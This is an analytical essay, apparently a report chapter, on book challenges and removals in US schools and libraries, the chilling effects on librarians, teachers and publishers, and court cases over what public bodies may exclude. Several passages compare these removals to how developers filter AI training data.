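People who defend the removals object to the word "ban". In January 2025 the US Department of Education dismissed 11 complaints about book removals and called the subject a "hoax", saying that districts were removing unsuitable material through sensible local procedures. Families can still buy the books or borrow them elsewhere. In a 2023 analysis, Max Eden, Jay Greene and Madison Marino, from two conservative think tanks, searched school catalogues for the titles on PEN America's 2021–22 list and found about three-quarters of them still there. Many of the removals had evidently been temporary, although a catalogue entry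 doesn't prove that a pupil can borrow the book.

According to CSBA's *The state of book censorship in US schools*, PEN America defines a ban broadly, as any action taken against a book because of its content that removes it or reduces pupils' access to it. This is useful to measure, since a book is little use to a pupil who can't borrow it for a whole school year. But most people probably take "ban" to mean something permanent, which is closer to the ALA's narrower definition. "Removal" and "restriction" are clearer words for most purposes.

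### Who files the challenges

A few people file most of the formal complaints. Hannah Natanson of the *Washington Post* (2023) obtained 1,065 challenges made in more than 100 districts during the 2021–22 school year and found that 11 people had filed 60% of them. In Florida, the *Tampa Bay Times* (2023) traced most of about 1,100 complaints to two people, a father in Clay County and the Escambia employee who had challenged *Tango*.

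The ALA attributes 92% of book challenges in 2025 to pressure groups and government decision makers, up from 72% in 2024, and less than 3% to parents. It calls these shares of challenges, but they appear to be shares of titles. The ALA says that 5,668 bans were 66% of the total, which implies a total of about 8,590 titles, counting a title again each time it was challenged. The 7,884 titles that it attributes to groups and officials are 92% of that total. An official who challenges 500 books therefore counts as much as 500 parents who challenge one each, so parents could make up far more than 3% of complainants.

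The 92% also combines different kinds of people. Pressure groups account for 21 percentage points, elected officials and other parts of government for 31, and library or school boards and administrators for 40. The ALA describes the decision makers as swayed by pressure groups. Some surely were, but others may have agreed with the complaints or feared breaking a new state law.

There is clearer evidence that the use of lists to challenge books has spread. The number of attempts fell from 821 in 2024 to 713 in 2025, according to American Libraries' *ALA Releases State of America's Libraries 2026 Report* (2026), while the number of different titles challenged stayed close to its record. Between 2001 and 2020, people challenged an average of 273 different titles a year. In 2025, 94% of the titles challenged were part of challenges to several titles at once.

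Officials also use lists and software to remove books without reading them. According to PEN America, administrators in other districts used a Tennessee district's list of 400 titles to find books to remove, and a Texas district removed *To Kill a Mockingbird* and 39 other titles after an AI review. Italie reports that PEN America found administrators relying increasingly on AI to decide which books to remove. These schools now choose books much as developers filter web pages, even though a school library is small enough for people to read the books they remove.

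Someone who files many complaints can still be right. The Gablers, who spent decades objecting to Texas textbooks, found hundreds of real errors. But the number of complaints is a poor measure of how many people object. One determined resident may have filed them all, and a board may mistake the long list for public anger.

### Who should have the last word

Supporters of parental and board control argue that schools act on behalf of parents. The law compels children to attend, taxpayers buy the books, and a parent can't inspect every shelf. The Texas standards must recognise parents as "the primary decision makers" about what a pupil can borrow. Whether a sexual scene is suitable for a 13-year-old is also largely a moral question, which training in librarianship doesn't settle, and librarians as a profession may differ on it from the families they serve. Voters can also remove a school board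 that gets it wrong, but not a librarian.

Librarians reply that a parent's authority covers only that parent's own child. A family that has a book removed also decides for other parents who wanted it. The recommended procedure still gives elected boards a role, since they approve the selection policy and can hear appeals. Librarians mainly object to boards changing the rules for one unpopular book, much as people might object to a legislature retrying individual court cases. Librarians can also point out that they have usually read more children's books than trustees have, and that the review committees in Escambia included parents.

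The parents' argument is much stronger for schools than for public libraries, which also serve adults. Public libraries still faced 51% of the attempts the ALA recorded in 2025, although school libraries accounted for 80% of the titles. Having trustees approve every purchase also delays each new book by at least a month while it waits for a vote, and some Texas librarians are already hesitant to order more books, as DeGuzman (2026) reported in *Texas librarians hesitant to discuss books, order more, they say*.

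It seems reasonable for an elected school board to have the last word if its members have read the book, considered the committee's report and published their reasons for disagreeing with it, because voters can then judge the decision. A board that removes several hundred books because another county did has a much weaker claim to the last word, since nobody accountable to local parents has judged whether the books are suitable.

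## How content is removed before anyone orders it

The disputes over textbooks and library books all began when somebody demanded a change. Librarians, teachers and publishers also leave out material that nobody has complained about, because they expect trouble if they include it. Holding back lawful material for this reason is called a chilling effect.

A teacher who fears losing their job over a book can remove it from the classroom without a challenge, a committee or a vote. Frank Strong, who teaches English at a charter school in Austin, once stocked 20 copies of Erika Sánchez's novel *I Am Not Your Perfect Mexican Daughter* in his classroom. It is one of nearly 2,200 books that Texas's lieutenant governor urged schools in August 2026 to remove. Strong told DeGuzman that teachers have to ask themselves, "Am I willing to lose my job over this particular book?" about each title they enter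 in a spreadsheet of their classroom's books.

### Why caution removes so much

Suppose a librarian is considering a novel that might break a rule. Let *p* be the chance that it does, *v* the value to her of buying a lawful book and *L* the penalty for buying an unlawful one. If she buys the novel, her expected gain is (1 − *p*)*v* and her expected loss is *pL*. If she doesn't, she gains and loses nothing. She should therefore buy it only if (1 − *p*)*v* > *pL*, or equivalently *p* < *v*/(*v* + *L*).

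The cut-off is 50% when *L* equals *v* and 1% when *L* is 99 times *v*. At a 1% cut-off, she would turn down a book that is 98% likely to be lawful. The table applies the formula to 1,000 borderline items whose chances of breaking the rule are spread evenly between 0 and 20%. On average, 900 of them are lawful and 100 are not.

| Penalty *L* | Cut-off | Items included | Unlawful items included | Lawful items lost |
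|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to *v* | 50% | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 9 times *v* | 10% | 500 | 25 | 425 |
| 99 times *v* | 1% | 50 | Fewer than 1 | 850 |

Raising the penalty from *v* to 9*v* keeps out 75 unlawful items and 425 lawful ones. Raising it again to 99*v* keeps out another 425 lawful items but only about 25 more unlawful ones.

Losing 850 lawful items might be worthwhile if each unlawful one would do enormous harm. Many people would accept that trade for text that helps someone make a biological weapon. But *v* and *L* are the gains and losses of the person choosing, which can differ greatly from everyone else's. Pupils get most of the benefit of a good novel, while the librarian who bought it may get no thanks and could lose her job if she buys the wrong one.

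Vague rules make this worse. A law that bans one named book leaves *p* at zero for all the others, but under a law that bans "indecent content", as the Texas library law does, *p* may exceed 1% for a large share of novels written for teenagers.

### What librarians report and what they buy

In a 2016 survey of 573 school librarians across all grade levels, School Library Journal found that more than nine in ten of those in elementary and middle schools had recently decided not to buy a book because of its potential for controversy. The survey came five years before the recent surge in challenges, so the habit is older than the laws that people now blame for it.

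Librarians' fear may have grown since then. School Library Journal's *Censorship Attempts Will Have a Long-lasting Impact on School Library Collections* reports that in 2022, 27% of 720 librarians said a formal challenge had influenced what they bought afterwards, and 14% had declined a book for fear of professional consequences. A year later, School Library Journal's *Book Challenges Are Having a Chilling Effect on School Librarians Nationwide* (2023) reports, 37% of 729 librarians said challenges had influenced their purchases. The share who had removed books voluntarily rose from 42% to 47%, while the share who had faced a challenge fell from 43% to 38%. With samples of this size, chance could plausibly explain the two five-point changes but is unlikely to explain the ten-point rise.

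Challenges could be falling because librarians are cautious about what they buy, since parents can't challenge a book the library never bought. One librarian in Texas decided not to buy Maia Kobabe's memoir *Gender Queer* because doing so might draw attention to similar titles.

But the figures also include ordinary professional judgment. A librarian in Minnesota reported removing old books with outdated language and harmful stereotypes, a decision that has little to do with fear of parents. Some respondents thought their colleagues were stocking books unsuitable for young children. The surveys can't distinguish a librarian who thinks a novel is too explicit for ten-year-olds from one who thinks it is suitable but is afraid to buy it.

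The samples are another problem. According to Ishizuka's *What Subject Matter Has Led You to Pass on Purchasing a Book?*, the journal emailed a random sample of school librarians in 2023, but in her note on the method she doesn't say how many it emailed, so readers can't calculate the response rate. Librarians who worry about censorship were probably more likely to reply, which would inflate the results. Others may not have wanted to admit to self-censorship, even anonymously, which would lower them.

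Some results suggest less self-censorship. School Library Journal's *Unnatural Selection* describes an earlier survey in which 75% of respondents said that past challenges had not affected their later choices. One respondent had found challenges impossible to predict. Education Week (2023) found that about 71% of library staff had suffered no personal consequences from book challenges and 8% had feared losing their jobs.

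Library catalogues are better evidence because they don't depend on what librarians will admit. The economist Kirsten Slungaard Mumma searched the catalogues of more than 6,600 public school libraries for recent titles. Education Week (2023) reported that schools in districts with a book challenge in 2021–22 were 55% less likely to have acquired any of 65 books about LGBTQ characters published the following summer. The gap was wider in districts where people had challenged more titles.

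However, only 82 schools in 43 districts had faced challenges, according to Chalkbeat's *Book challenges may have ‘chilling effects’ on new LGBTQ books*. Those districts might also have bought fewer such books without any challenges. The published article, *Politics and Children's Books* (Slungaard Mumma, 2024), found that libraries in conservative areas had fewer titles on LGBTQ subjects, racism or abortion, and more Christian fiction. If librarians there share local tastes, or buy what pupils ask for, part of the 55% gap isn't a chilling effect.

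### Teachers with no law to obey

In early 2022, a quarter of US public school teachers said school or district leaders had told them to limit discussion of political and social issues, according to the research institute RAND (2023). A year later, about two-thirds of a nationally representative sample of 1,439 teachers told RAND they had decided on their own to limit such discussion.

CSBA's *Policies restricting teaching of controversial topics impact educators* reports that 55% of teachers under no state or local restriction limited discussions of controversial topics anyway. RAND's *Seven Takeaways on How Teachers Are Reacting to Restrictions on Discussing Race* (2024) gives figures of 63% for teachers with only a state restriction and over 80% for those with only a local one.

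Some of the 55% may reflect the laws' influence, since teachers hear about laws in other states. But a maths teacher may avoid talking about abortion because it is irrelevant to the subject, and would have done so ten years ago. The eight-point gap between teachers with a state restriction and those with none suggests a smaller effect from state laws, although the two groups may differ in other ways. Local rules may matter more because a principal is more likely than a state official to notice a lesson.

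Teachers under restrictions cited fear of losing their jobs or licences, while teachers not under restrictions cited a lack of guidance from school leaders, according to K-12 Dive. Both groups feared upsetting parents. A career-ending penalty can change behaviour even if schools seldom impose it.

Woo, Diliberti and colleagues report in *Instruction About Social and Political Topics in K–12 Public Schools* on RAND's 2024 survey of 1,479 teachers, which had a completion rate of 48.3%. In the 20 states that restricted teaching on race, gender or sexual orientation, 23% of teachers expected to cover stories or histories about LGBTQ people that year, compared with 47% elsewhere. For gender identity, the figures were 30% and 53%. Only six of the 20 states explicitly prohibited teaching about sexual orientation or gender identity, so many teachers were apparently avoiding subjects that their state's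 law didn't name.

Both gaps remained after the researchers controlled for characteristics of the teachers, schools and communities, but a ten-point gap in teaching about climate change did not. Teachers in both groups of states were also about equally likely to cover stories about people of colour. The laws therefore don't seem to have chilled teaching on every sensitive subject.

Woo and colleagues warn that their results are descriptive. Teachers were estimating what they had taught and predicting what they would teach, and some may have given the answer they thought sounded best. The survey also doesn't show how they taught a subject, so a teacher who cut a week on segregation to five minutes would still count as having covered it.

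Later polls suggest that teachers remain cautious. EdChoice's *School Year Off to Rocky Start in New Teacher Survey* found that 56% of teachers in September 2025 said they limited political and social discussion on their own initiative, up 13 points since spring. Private school teachers changed their lessons about as often as public school teachers and felt more pressure from parents. Most of the state restrictions apply only to public schools, so the laws can't fully explain these changes. The Zinn Education Project's *Freedom to Teach and Learn Report* (2026) collects accounts from more than 610 educators, which are useful as examples of chilling. But the project campaigns on how schools teach history, so its respondents may not be typical of teachers.

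### Publishers who edit in advance

Studies Weekly, which supplies lessons to 45,000 schools, removed references to race from some of the social studies materials it prepared for a Florida textbook review. The state had recently restricted teaching about race through the Stop W.O.K.E. Act. The *New York Times* compared three versions of the company's first-grade lesson on Rosa Parks, who refused to give up her bus seat to a white passenger in 1955 (History News Network carries an extract). The version already in use in Florida schools explained the segregation law, but an updated version prepared for the review didn't mention race. PEN America showed that the company also cut the phrase "because of how he looked" from a lesson on Fred Korematsu, who resisted the internment of Japanese Americans.

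Florida's education department told the *Times* that it had rejected the publisher over a bureaucratic mistake, and that leaving out race went further than the law required and would not comply with it. The department had an obvious reason to say this once the story was public, but if it was right, the publisher had deleted the lesson's central fact to meet a requirement that wasn't in the law. According to Snopes, Studies Weekly blamed employees who had bypassed its usual checks in the last hours before the deadline, and it put race back into the story. It is unclear which version the state received.

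The *Times* obtained some of the drafts from a progressive parents' group that opposes book removals. Publishers rarely release early drafts, so nobody knows how common such edits are.

Tennessee prosecuted the teacher John Scopes in 1925 for teaching evolution, and a 1926 revision of George Hunter's *A Civic Biology*, the state-approved textbook in the case, dropped the word "evolution". Judith Grabiner and Peter Miller argued in *Effects of the Scopes Trial* (1974) that publishers widely reduced their coverage of evolution after the trial. Ronald Ladouceur disputed this in 2008, pointing to popular textbooks that had kept evolution, so a few famous edits are weak evidence of what the whole market did.

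Publishers can also lose sales by leaving things out, as they did in California in 1985 over evolution. If omitting a lawful item brings a penalty *M*, the cut-off rises to (*v* + *M*)/(*v* + *M* + *L*). With *L* at 99 times *v* and *M* at 9 times *v*, a cautious publisher would include items with up to a 9% chance of breaking the rule, instead of 1%.

### When a removal finds a book new readers

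Publicity about a book's removal can lead more people to borrow it. In *Book Bans in American Libraries*, Ananthakrishnan, Basavaraj and colleagues (2025) used records from a large library supplier to study loans in 38 states between January 2021 and June 2022. They compared the 25 most frequently banned titles with 349 books on other subjects that people had borrowed about as often before the bans. In the six months after a title's first ban anywhere in the country, its loans rose by about 12% relative to the comparison books.

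Loans of the banned books also rose in states with no bans. The increase was about 25% for authors who had written fewer books and close to zero for more experienced ones, which suggests that the bans worked as advertising. It was also much larger for titles that were highly visible on Twitter. In Seattle, where the records include borrowers' ages, under-18s borrowed more of the banned books after bans in other states.

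This is good evidence against the idea that a ban always reduces reading, but it applies to only 25 of the 468 banned titles in the sample. The researchers found no clear effect on the other 443. They also had only statewide figures, so if a school removed a novel and adults in a nearby city then borrowed it more often, the data would show an increase even though the school's pupils had lost access. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell what happened to reading in the places with the bans.

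The study also can't measure the effect of caution, because when a librarian quietly decides not to order a book, there is no meeting to report and no list for readers to seek out. A filter that removes a web page before training attracts just as little public attention.

### What the model predicts for training data

A developer is likely to remove too much text if a rule is vague, the fine is large and software can delete pages at almost no cost. Suppose a collection has a billion pages, and one in a thousand breaks a rule. A filter that catches 99% of those pages and wrongly flags 2% of the others would remove 990,000 unlawful pages and about 20 million lawful ones. Each flagged page would have about a 5% chance of being unlawful, so by the formula above, a developer should discard it if *L* is more than about 20 times *v*.

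A fine could easily make *L* that large, because a single page is worth so little. If a corpus of 10 trillion tokens were worth $1 billion to its developer, the health clinic's 300-word page would be worth about four cents. Seven seconds of work by a reviewer paid $20 an hour would cost that much. If checking a page costs *c*, checking it is better than deleting it unread only when (1 − *p*)*v* is greater than *c*.

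Software can also reduce the work of checking, as O'Brien and colleagues' second classifier did. Large penalties therefore don't have to cause large losses of lawful pages, but a developer has to value those pages enough to build a second check. Developers seem least likely to do this for subjects that benchmarks don't test. Losing 2% of a corpus might not affect a model's scores, even if the 2% included most of the plain advice on sexual health.

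Rules that apply to whole sources could remove even more lawful text. China, for example, requires developers to reject any source with more than 5% illegal or harmful content. And if data teams respond to rules as teachers do, a company's instructions to its own team may affect the corpus more than the law that prompted them.

Stranisci et al. and Dodge et al. measured some of this over-removal but did not determine its cause. No law required Google's researchers to use the C4 blocklist, so they are more likely to have used it because it was convenient than because they feared a fine.

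To measure a chilling effect, researchers would need a developer's filters from before and after a new penalty. They could run both versions on the same Common Crawl snapshot and ask readers to judge a random sample of the pages that only the newer version removed. There seems to be no such published comparison, and the leading developers keep their filters private, so outsiders can't make one for them.

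## What courts have allowed public bodies to exclude

When a school board removes a book or a state drops a subject, people who object can sue. In the United States they usually rely on the First Amendment, which limits governments but not private companies. One of its clauses protects freedom of speech, and another stops governments from establishing a religion. Judges have tried several tests for what a public body may leave out and still disagree about which to use. Each federal appeals court covers its own group of states, and its rulings don't bind the other appeals courts, so what a public body may exclude depends partly on where it is.

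### Bans with a religious purpose

In 1928 Arkansas voters made it a crime for teachers in state-funded schools to teach that humans descended from other animals, or to use a textbook that taught this. Susan Epperson, a biology teacher in Little Rock, sued in 1965 after her school adopted a textbook with a chapter on evolution. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law in *Epperson v. Arkansas* (1968). Justice Abe Fortas wrote that Arkansas had cut one theory out of biology only because it conflicted with a particular religious account of human origins.

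Justice Hugo Black agreed with the result, but because he thought the law was too vague. He saw nothing to stop a state from withdrawing any subject it considered too controversial for schools. The ruling doesn't clearly forbid this, so a state that dropped human origins altogether, and gave no religious reason, might well have won.

In 1981, Louisiana required schools that taught evolution to teach "creation science" as well. Legislators said they wanted to protect academic freedom. In *Edwards v. Aguillard* (1987), seven of the nine justices rejected this explanation, because teachers had already been free to present any scientific theory and the law gave them no new freedom. Justice Antonin Scalia objected that legislators vote for many reasons, so a court can hardly identify a single purpose behind a law.

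In 2004 the school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, decided that biology pupils should hear a statement about gaps in the theory of evolution. It offered intelligent design, the idea that living things show the work of a designer, as an alternative, and recommended a textbook called *Of Pandas and People*. Parents sued, and Judge John Jones heard evidence for about six weeks. The parents' lawyers had obtained early drafts of the textbook, which showed that after the *Edwards* ruling its writers had replaced "creation" with "intelligent design" but kept nearly the same definition. One draft contained "cdesign proponentsists", left over from a failed attempt to change "creationists" to "design proponents".

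Judge John Jones ruled in *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* (2005) that the board had acted for religious reasons and that intelligent design is not science. By then, voters had defeated all eight board members who were up for election. Their successors didn't appeal, so the ruling never became binding outside Dover.

These cases help only when officials act for religious reasons, so they would not help someone who thinks a board cut a lesson on climate change to please the oil industry. They may also help less than they once did. The Supreme Court decided *Edwards* using a three-part test that required courts to examine a law's purpose. It abandoned that test in *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), though it did not overrule *Edwards*. Families with their own religious objections have usually asked to withdraw their children from a lesson, as in *Mozert* and *Mahmoud*,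 rather than asking a court to change it for everyone.

### A reasonable educational purpose

In 1983 a high school principal in Missouri removed two pages from the student newspaper because of articles about teenage pregnancy and divorce. He worried that readers could identify the pregnant pupils, and that a father criticised in the divorce article had no chance to reply. The Supreme Court sided with the school by 5 votes to 3 in *Hazelwood School District v. Kuhlmeier* (1988). It held that schools may control expression they sponsor if doing so is "reasonably related to legitimate pedagogical concerns".

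A year later the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, applied this test to a textbook. Columbia County in Florida had used a state-approved humanities anthology in an optional course for older high school pupils. After a complaint about Chaucer's *Miller's Tale* and Aristophanes' *Lysistrata*, a review committee recommended keeping the book but not assigning those two works. The school board stopped using the book. In *Virgil v. School Board of Columbia County* (1989), the judges seriously doubted that either work could harm pupils who were nearly adults, but they upheld the board's decision because limiting sexual content and vulgar language is a legitimate concern and the works were still available in the school library.

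This test asks only whether a board's objection is reasonable, and a board can nearly always find an acceptable reason. A board that dislikes a novel's politics can object to a sex scene instead, and the judge may never learn the real reason. The test also suits library books less well than school newspapers or assigned textbooks, because pupils might think the school approves of what it publishes or assigns, whereas they pick a library book themselves from thousands.

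### Motive

In 1975 members of the Island Trees school board on Long Island obtained lists of objectionable books from a conservative parents' group. They found several in their school libraries and had them removed, calling the books "anti-American" and "just plain filthy". A committee of parents and staff recommended returning some of them, but the board largely ignored the committee's advice and banned nine, including Kurt Vonnegut's *Slaughterhouse-Five* and a collection of stories by Black writers edited by Langston Hughes. Steven Pico and four other students sued.

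In *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982), five of the nine Supreme Court justices voted to send the case back for a trial about the board's motives, but no majority agreed on the law. Justice William Brennan wrote that a school board may not remove library books to deny pupils access to ideas it dislikes, but may remove books that are pervasively vulgar or educationally unsuitable. Two justices fully agreed with him. Harry Blackmun accepted the rule but not Brennan's view that it follows from a right to receive information. Byron White, who supplied the fifth vote, endorsed no rule and wanted to know first why the board had removed the books. The board then put the books back, so there was never a trial.

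When a Supreme Court decision has no majority opinion, lower courts are supposed to follow the narrowest reasoning that supports the result. In *Pico*, that is Justice White's concurrence, and judges still disagree about whether it contains a rule. Justice Brennan's plurality opinion is limited to removals from school libraries, so it doesn't cover classroom textbooks or books that a library never bought.

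Still, seven justices agreed that a Democratic school board could not remove every book by or favourable to Republicans. Brennan gave the example, and three of the four dissenters conceded the point. Excluding material because of the opinion it expresses is called viewpoint discrimination, and courts almost always forbid governments from doing this to private speakers.

Motive is hard to prove, especially when board members had different reasons or didn't state them. A motive test also gives officials an incentive to say as little as possible, because their explanation of why they disagree with a book can be used as evidence in a lawsuit. But voters need those explanations to judge the board.

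### Government speech

A government can run a campaign against smoking without giving equal time to tobacco companies. The Free Speech Clause doesn't limit what a government says when it expresses its own message, a rule US courts call the government speech doctrine. People who disagree with the message can vote against the government. The Supreme Court extended the doctrine to other people's work in *Pleasant Grove City v. Summum* (2009). A Utah city had accepted a privately donated Ten Commandments monument for a park and refused one from Summum, a religious group. The court allowed this because the city was presenting its own image when it chose monuments.

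The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had already applied the doctrine to textbooks in *Chiras v. Miller* (2005). In 2001 the Texas State Board of Education rejected an environmental science textbook by Daniel Chiras. Conservative groups, including the Texas Public Policy Foundation, had called the book hostile to Christianity and free enterprise. Chiras and a student sued and lost. The judges held that when the board chooses textbooks it is delivering the state's message, so it doesn't have to be neutral between viewpoints.

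This reasoning is fairly persuasive for textbooks, because schools assign them to teach the state's curriculum. But it leaves an author with no free-speech remedy, however bad the board's reasons were. The board's rejections also have more force now than in 2001, because the 2025 law made them binding on districts.

### The Llano County ruling

A public library has no curriculum and serves adults as well as children. In 2021, residents of Llano County, a rural part of Texas with about 21,000 people, began asking officials to remove children's books such as *I Broke My Butt!* Two of them kept borrowing these books so that nobody else could. Another sent the county's top official a list of library books that she called "pornographic filth". Within a week, the library director removed eight of the listed titles, although she hadn't read any of the eight. The removed books included Isabel Wilkerson's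 *Caste* and a history of the Ku Klux Klan for teenagers. The county then dissolved the library's advisory board and appointed several of the complainants to a new one, which closed its meetings to the public.

Seven library users sued a county for removing 17 books. The county argued that the removals were routine weeding, which means discarding worn, outdated or unused books. But the head librarian of the Llano branch testified that 11 of the removals broke the library's weeding rules, and the county's lawyers didn't cross-examine her. A trial judge ordered the library to return all 17 books until the case was over. On appeal, one judge thought all 17 removals were improper, a second thought only eight were, and a third would have allowed them all, so the order was reduced to eight books. Seventeen judges of the Fifth Circuit then reheard the case together and dismissed the free-speech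 claims by 10 votes to 7.

In *Little v. Llano County* (2025), all ten judges in the majority agreed that library users can't invoke a right to receive information to challenge a library's choice of books. Judge Duncan's opinion gave a second, separate reason, that those choices are government speech, but Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod and Judges Catharina Haynes and Cory Wilson did not join that part. Because only seven judges supported it, it isn't a holding of the court.

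Summaries of the Fifth Circuit's ruling differ on how many judges supported the government speech conclusion. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit*, a law blog post from the day of the ruling, counted seven votes for it. A later post, from The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), attributed it to the 10–7 majority. A library user in Texas loses either way, but the difference could matter to an author or publisher, whose complaint would be about their own speech rather than a right to receive someone else's.

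Duncan argued that earlier cases protect people's right to hear from each other without government interference, and that none obliges a government to supply a book. He added that if patrons could sue over a removal, they could equally sue over a refusal to buy, and that they can get the book elsewhere. His best argument was about how to tell permitted removals from forbidden ones. He asked whether a library could discard a racist book by a former Klansman, and the plaintiffs' lawyer answered that it couldn't if its reason was dislike of the book's view. But librarians make such choices all the time. A handbook published by the American Library Association advises them to weed out items "reflecting stereotypes or outdated thinking", and removing books for those reasons is viewpoint discrimination in the ordinary sense of the words.

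Judge Stephen Higginson, writing for the seven dissenters, replied that the plaintiffs asked only that officials not remove books to suppress the ideas in them, not that the county buy any book or keep one for ever. A library has many reasons not to buy a book, starting with its budget, but few reasons to remove one, so a removal is better evidence of a bad motive. He also pointed out that the dissenters in *Pico* had relied on a school's duty to teach children and had said that pupils could still find the books at the public library, whereas Llano County had removed books from the public library itself. When the judges asked whether officials could remove every book about hunting, the county's lawyer said he believed the Speech Clause would allow it, though he hoped political pressure would prevent it.

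Higginson needed to say whether his rule would let a library discard the Klansman's book, and he never did. That case is difficult, but not every case is. Judges often have to decide why somebody acted, for example when an employee claims to have lost a job because of race. When a director removes eight books that a complainant had listed, without reading them, it isn't especially hard to work out why.

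The Supreme Court declined to hear *Little v. Llano County* on December 8, 2025, according to SCOTUSblog. That refusal sets no precedent, so the Fifth Circuit's ruling binds only the three states in that circuit.

### Iowa, Florida and the military schools

Iowa's Senate File 496 of 2023 bars school libraries from having any book with "descriptions or visual depictions of a sex act". Publishers, authors, teachers and students sued, and a trial judge temporarily blocked the law. The Eighth Circuit, which covers Iowa and six other states, lifted the block in its first ruling, *GLBT Youth in IA Schools v. Reynolds* (2024), because the trial judge had not properly weighed the law's valid uses against its invalid ones. But the court also rejected Iowa's argument that placing and removing library books is government speech, as Publishers Weekly reported in *Appeals Court Delivers a Mixed Decision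 in Iowa Book Banning Case* (2024).

The judges relied on three questions from a 2022 Supreme Court case about flags outside Boston's city hall: whether governments have traditionally used this kind of expression to send messages, who the public would think is speaking, and how closely the government controlled what was said. They reasoned that a good school library might include Marx, Hitler and Tocqueville, so a state speaking through all its books would be contradicting itself.

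Duncan called this an error. He argued that a library speaks by choosing books, as a museum does by hanging both Rembrandt and Warhol, and that its message is only that these works are worth reading. Readers don't take *Mein Kampf* as the librarian's opinion, but they take a library's selection as some kind of recommendation, so each court seems partly right. The museum comparison works best when somebody has judged each item, so it is a poor fit for a state law that removes every book with a sex scene, including those that librarians strongly recommend. Private developers might also compare themselves to editors or curators to resist government control of their training data.

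The Iowa trial judge blocked the book provision again in March 2025, and the Eighth Circuit lifted the block for a second time on April 6, 2026. According to op de Beeck (2026), in *PRH, Iowa Safe Schools Petition Appeals Court*, the panel treated the choice of school library books as school-sponsored speech, which is subject to the lenient test from *Hazelwood*. The 2024 opinion had suggested this approach. Judge Erickson (2026), writing for a unanimous panel, used neither *Pico*'s motive test nor the full government speech doctrine. ABA Journal's *8th Circuit allows Iowa book ban to take effect* quotes the court's statement that school libraries exist "to advance the school curriculum", which may involve limiting some expression.

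The Eighth Circuit therefore no longer clearly disagrees with the Fifth. In a preliminary ruling on who is likely to win, its judges concluded that officials probably have broad but not unlimited power over school libraries. The court refused to rehear the case, and the publishers filed an amended complaint on July 27, according to BookBrowse's *PRH initiates new phase of Iowa book ban case*.

Federal trial judges in Florida have reached opposite results. In *Penguin Random House LLC v. Gibson* (M.D. Fla. 2025), Judge Carlos Mendoza ruled against the state. He found that a 2023 state law's ban on school library books that describe sexual conduct was too broad because it covered books regardless of their value as a whole. He also rejected the government speech argument, reasoning that a blanket legislative ban overrides the judgment of the people who select individual books and expresses hardly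 any message. The following month, another judge ruled for the Escambia County school board, which had removed *And Tango Makes Three*, a picture book about two male penguins.

Both cases went to the Eleventh Circuit, which had apparently decided neither by early December 2026. At the *Gibson* hearing in April, two judges tested how far Florida's argument went. Bloomberg Law's *Book Removal Is ‘Government Speech,’ Florida Tells 11th Circuit* (2026) reports that the state accepted that a school library could lawfully stock only Republican authors, or only pamphlets supporting one candidate. Seven justices in *Pico* had thought a board could not do anything like this. In the other appeal, the authors argued that the trial judge had invented an exception that lets governments regulate private speech, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Urged To Undo School's Ban On Penguins Book*.

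The clearest recent win for readers came against the schools that the US Department of Defense runs for military families. In 2025 the schools removed nearly 600 library books and some lessons in response to President Trump's executive orders on gender and race. Twelve pupils sued, and that October Judge Patricia Giles ordered the department to return the material to the five schools they attended. She found that officials had likely removed it for political rather than educational reasons.

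Her order shows that a successful lawsuit may change little. It did not cover pupils at the department's more than 150 other schools. Military families move often, and a plaintiff who changed schools could lose the protection. Giles has since extended the order to cover each plaintiff at any school the department runs, according to Law360's *DOD Book Ban Injunction Will Follow Transferring Students*. Both sides have appealed to the Fourth Circuit, where the Authors Guild (2026) and two publishers filed a brief supporting the pupils.

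### Making a rule and applying it

If motive matters, the people who voted are the obvious witnesses. PEN America, Penguin Random House and several authors and families wanted to question members of the Escambia County board about why they removed books. The members refused, although the board's lawyers had already questioned pupils who were suing it, including a seven-year-old (WFSU, 2026). The members cited legislative privilege, a rule that lets lawmakers refuse to testify about how they made a law, so that they can debate and vote without worrying about being cross-examined later.

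The Eleventh Circuit ruled against the board members on October 19, 2026, in a split decision. Judge Brasher (2026) explained in *PEN American Center, Inc. v. Escambia County School District* that the privilege covers legislative acts but not administrative ones. Adopting a policy on which books to remove is a legislative act, while deciding whether a particular book breaks that policy is an administrative one.

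The details of Escambia's procedure supported this conclusion, because the process looks much more like deciding a case than writing a law. Someone files a written objection, and staff either remove the book or send it to a committee of residents. A person unhappy with the result can appeal to the board within ten business days. The board then considers the evidence at a public meeting, announces whether the book meets the policy and gives reasons for any removal. The state magistrate who can review a decision to keep a book must be a lawyer with at least five years' experience in administrative law.

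The ruling concerns only testimony, so it doesn't settle whether the removals were lawful or whether members were immune from suit. The members' answers may not matter either. If the Eleventh Circuit decides that choosing library books is government speech, a board's motives will be irrelevant to a free-speech claim. The plaintiffs told the court that the case could move quickly to a decision once it had ruled on *Gibson* and *Tango*, according to their filing in Protect Democracy (2025).

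The distinction could also reward sweeping decisions. Board members who read one novel and vote to remove it have applied a rule and may have to explain themselves under oath, while members who ban a whole category of books have made a rule and can decline to explain. Some decisions fall between the two, such as the Escambia board's June 2025 order that the superintendent remove, "without further review", unsuitable books that appeared on a state list. The order had the form of a general instruction, but anyone could have looked up which titles it would remove.

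The problem would be worse for training data, because a filter is a rule that applies without anyone deciding each case. If a public body wrote the filter and courts followed the Eleventh Circuit's distinction, the body's members could probably refuse to testify about the words on a blocklist. They could be questioned only about the few decisions made on individual pages or websites, which matter much less.

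### Japan's textbook lawsuits

Japanese courts have reviewed, passage by passage, what officials wanted to cut from a textbook. Publishers must submit school textbooks to the education ministry, which can demand changes before it approves them. In 1963 the ministry rejected a high school history of Japan by the historian Saburō Ienaga, partly because officials thought it described the Second World War too gloomily. He filed three lawsuits, in 1965, 1967 and 1984, and the last one ended in 1997.

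Ienaga mainly argued that the whole system was unconstitutional censorship. A Tokyo court partly agreed in 1970, but Japan's Supreme Court held in 1993 that approval was not censorship, since anyone could still publish a rejected manuscript as an ordinary book. The ministry had discretion over what went into textbooks, but a decision was unlawful if it rested on a serious misreading of the manuscript or of the state of scholarship at the time.

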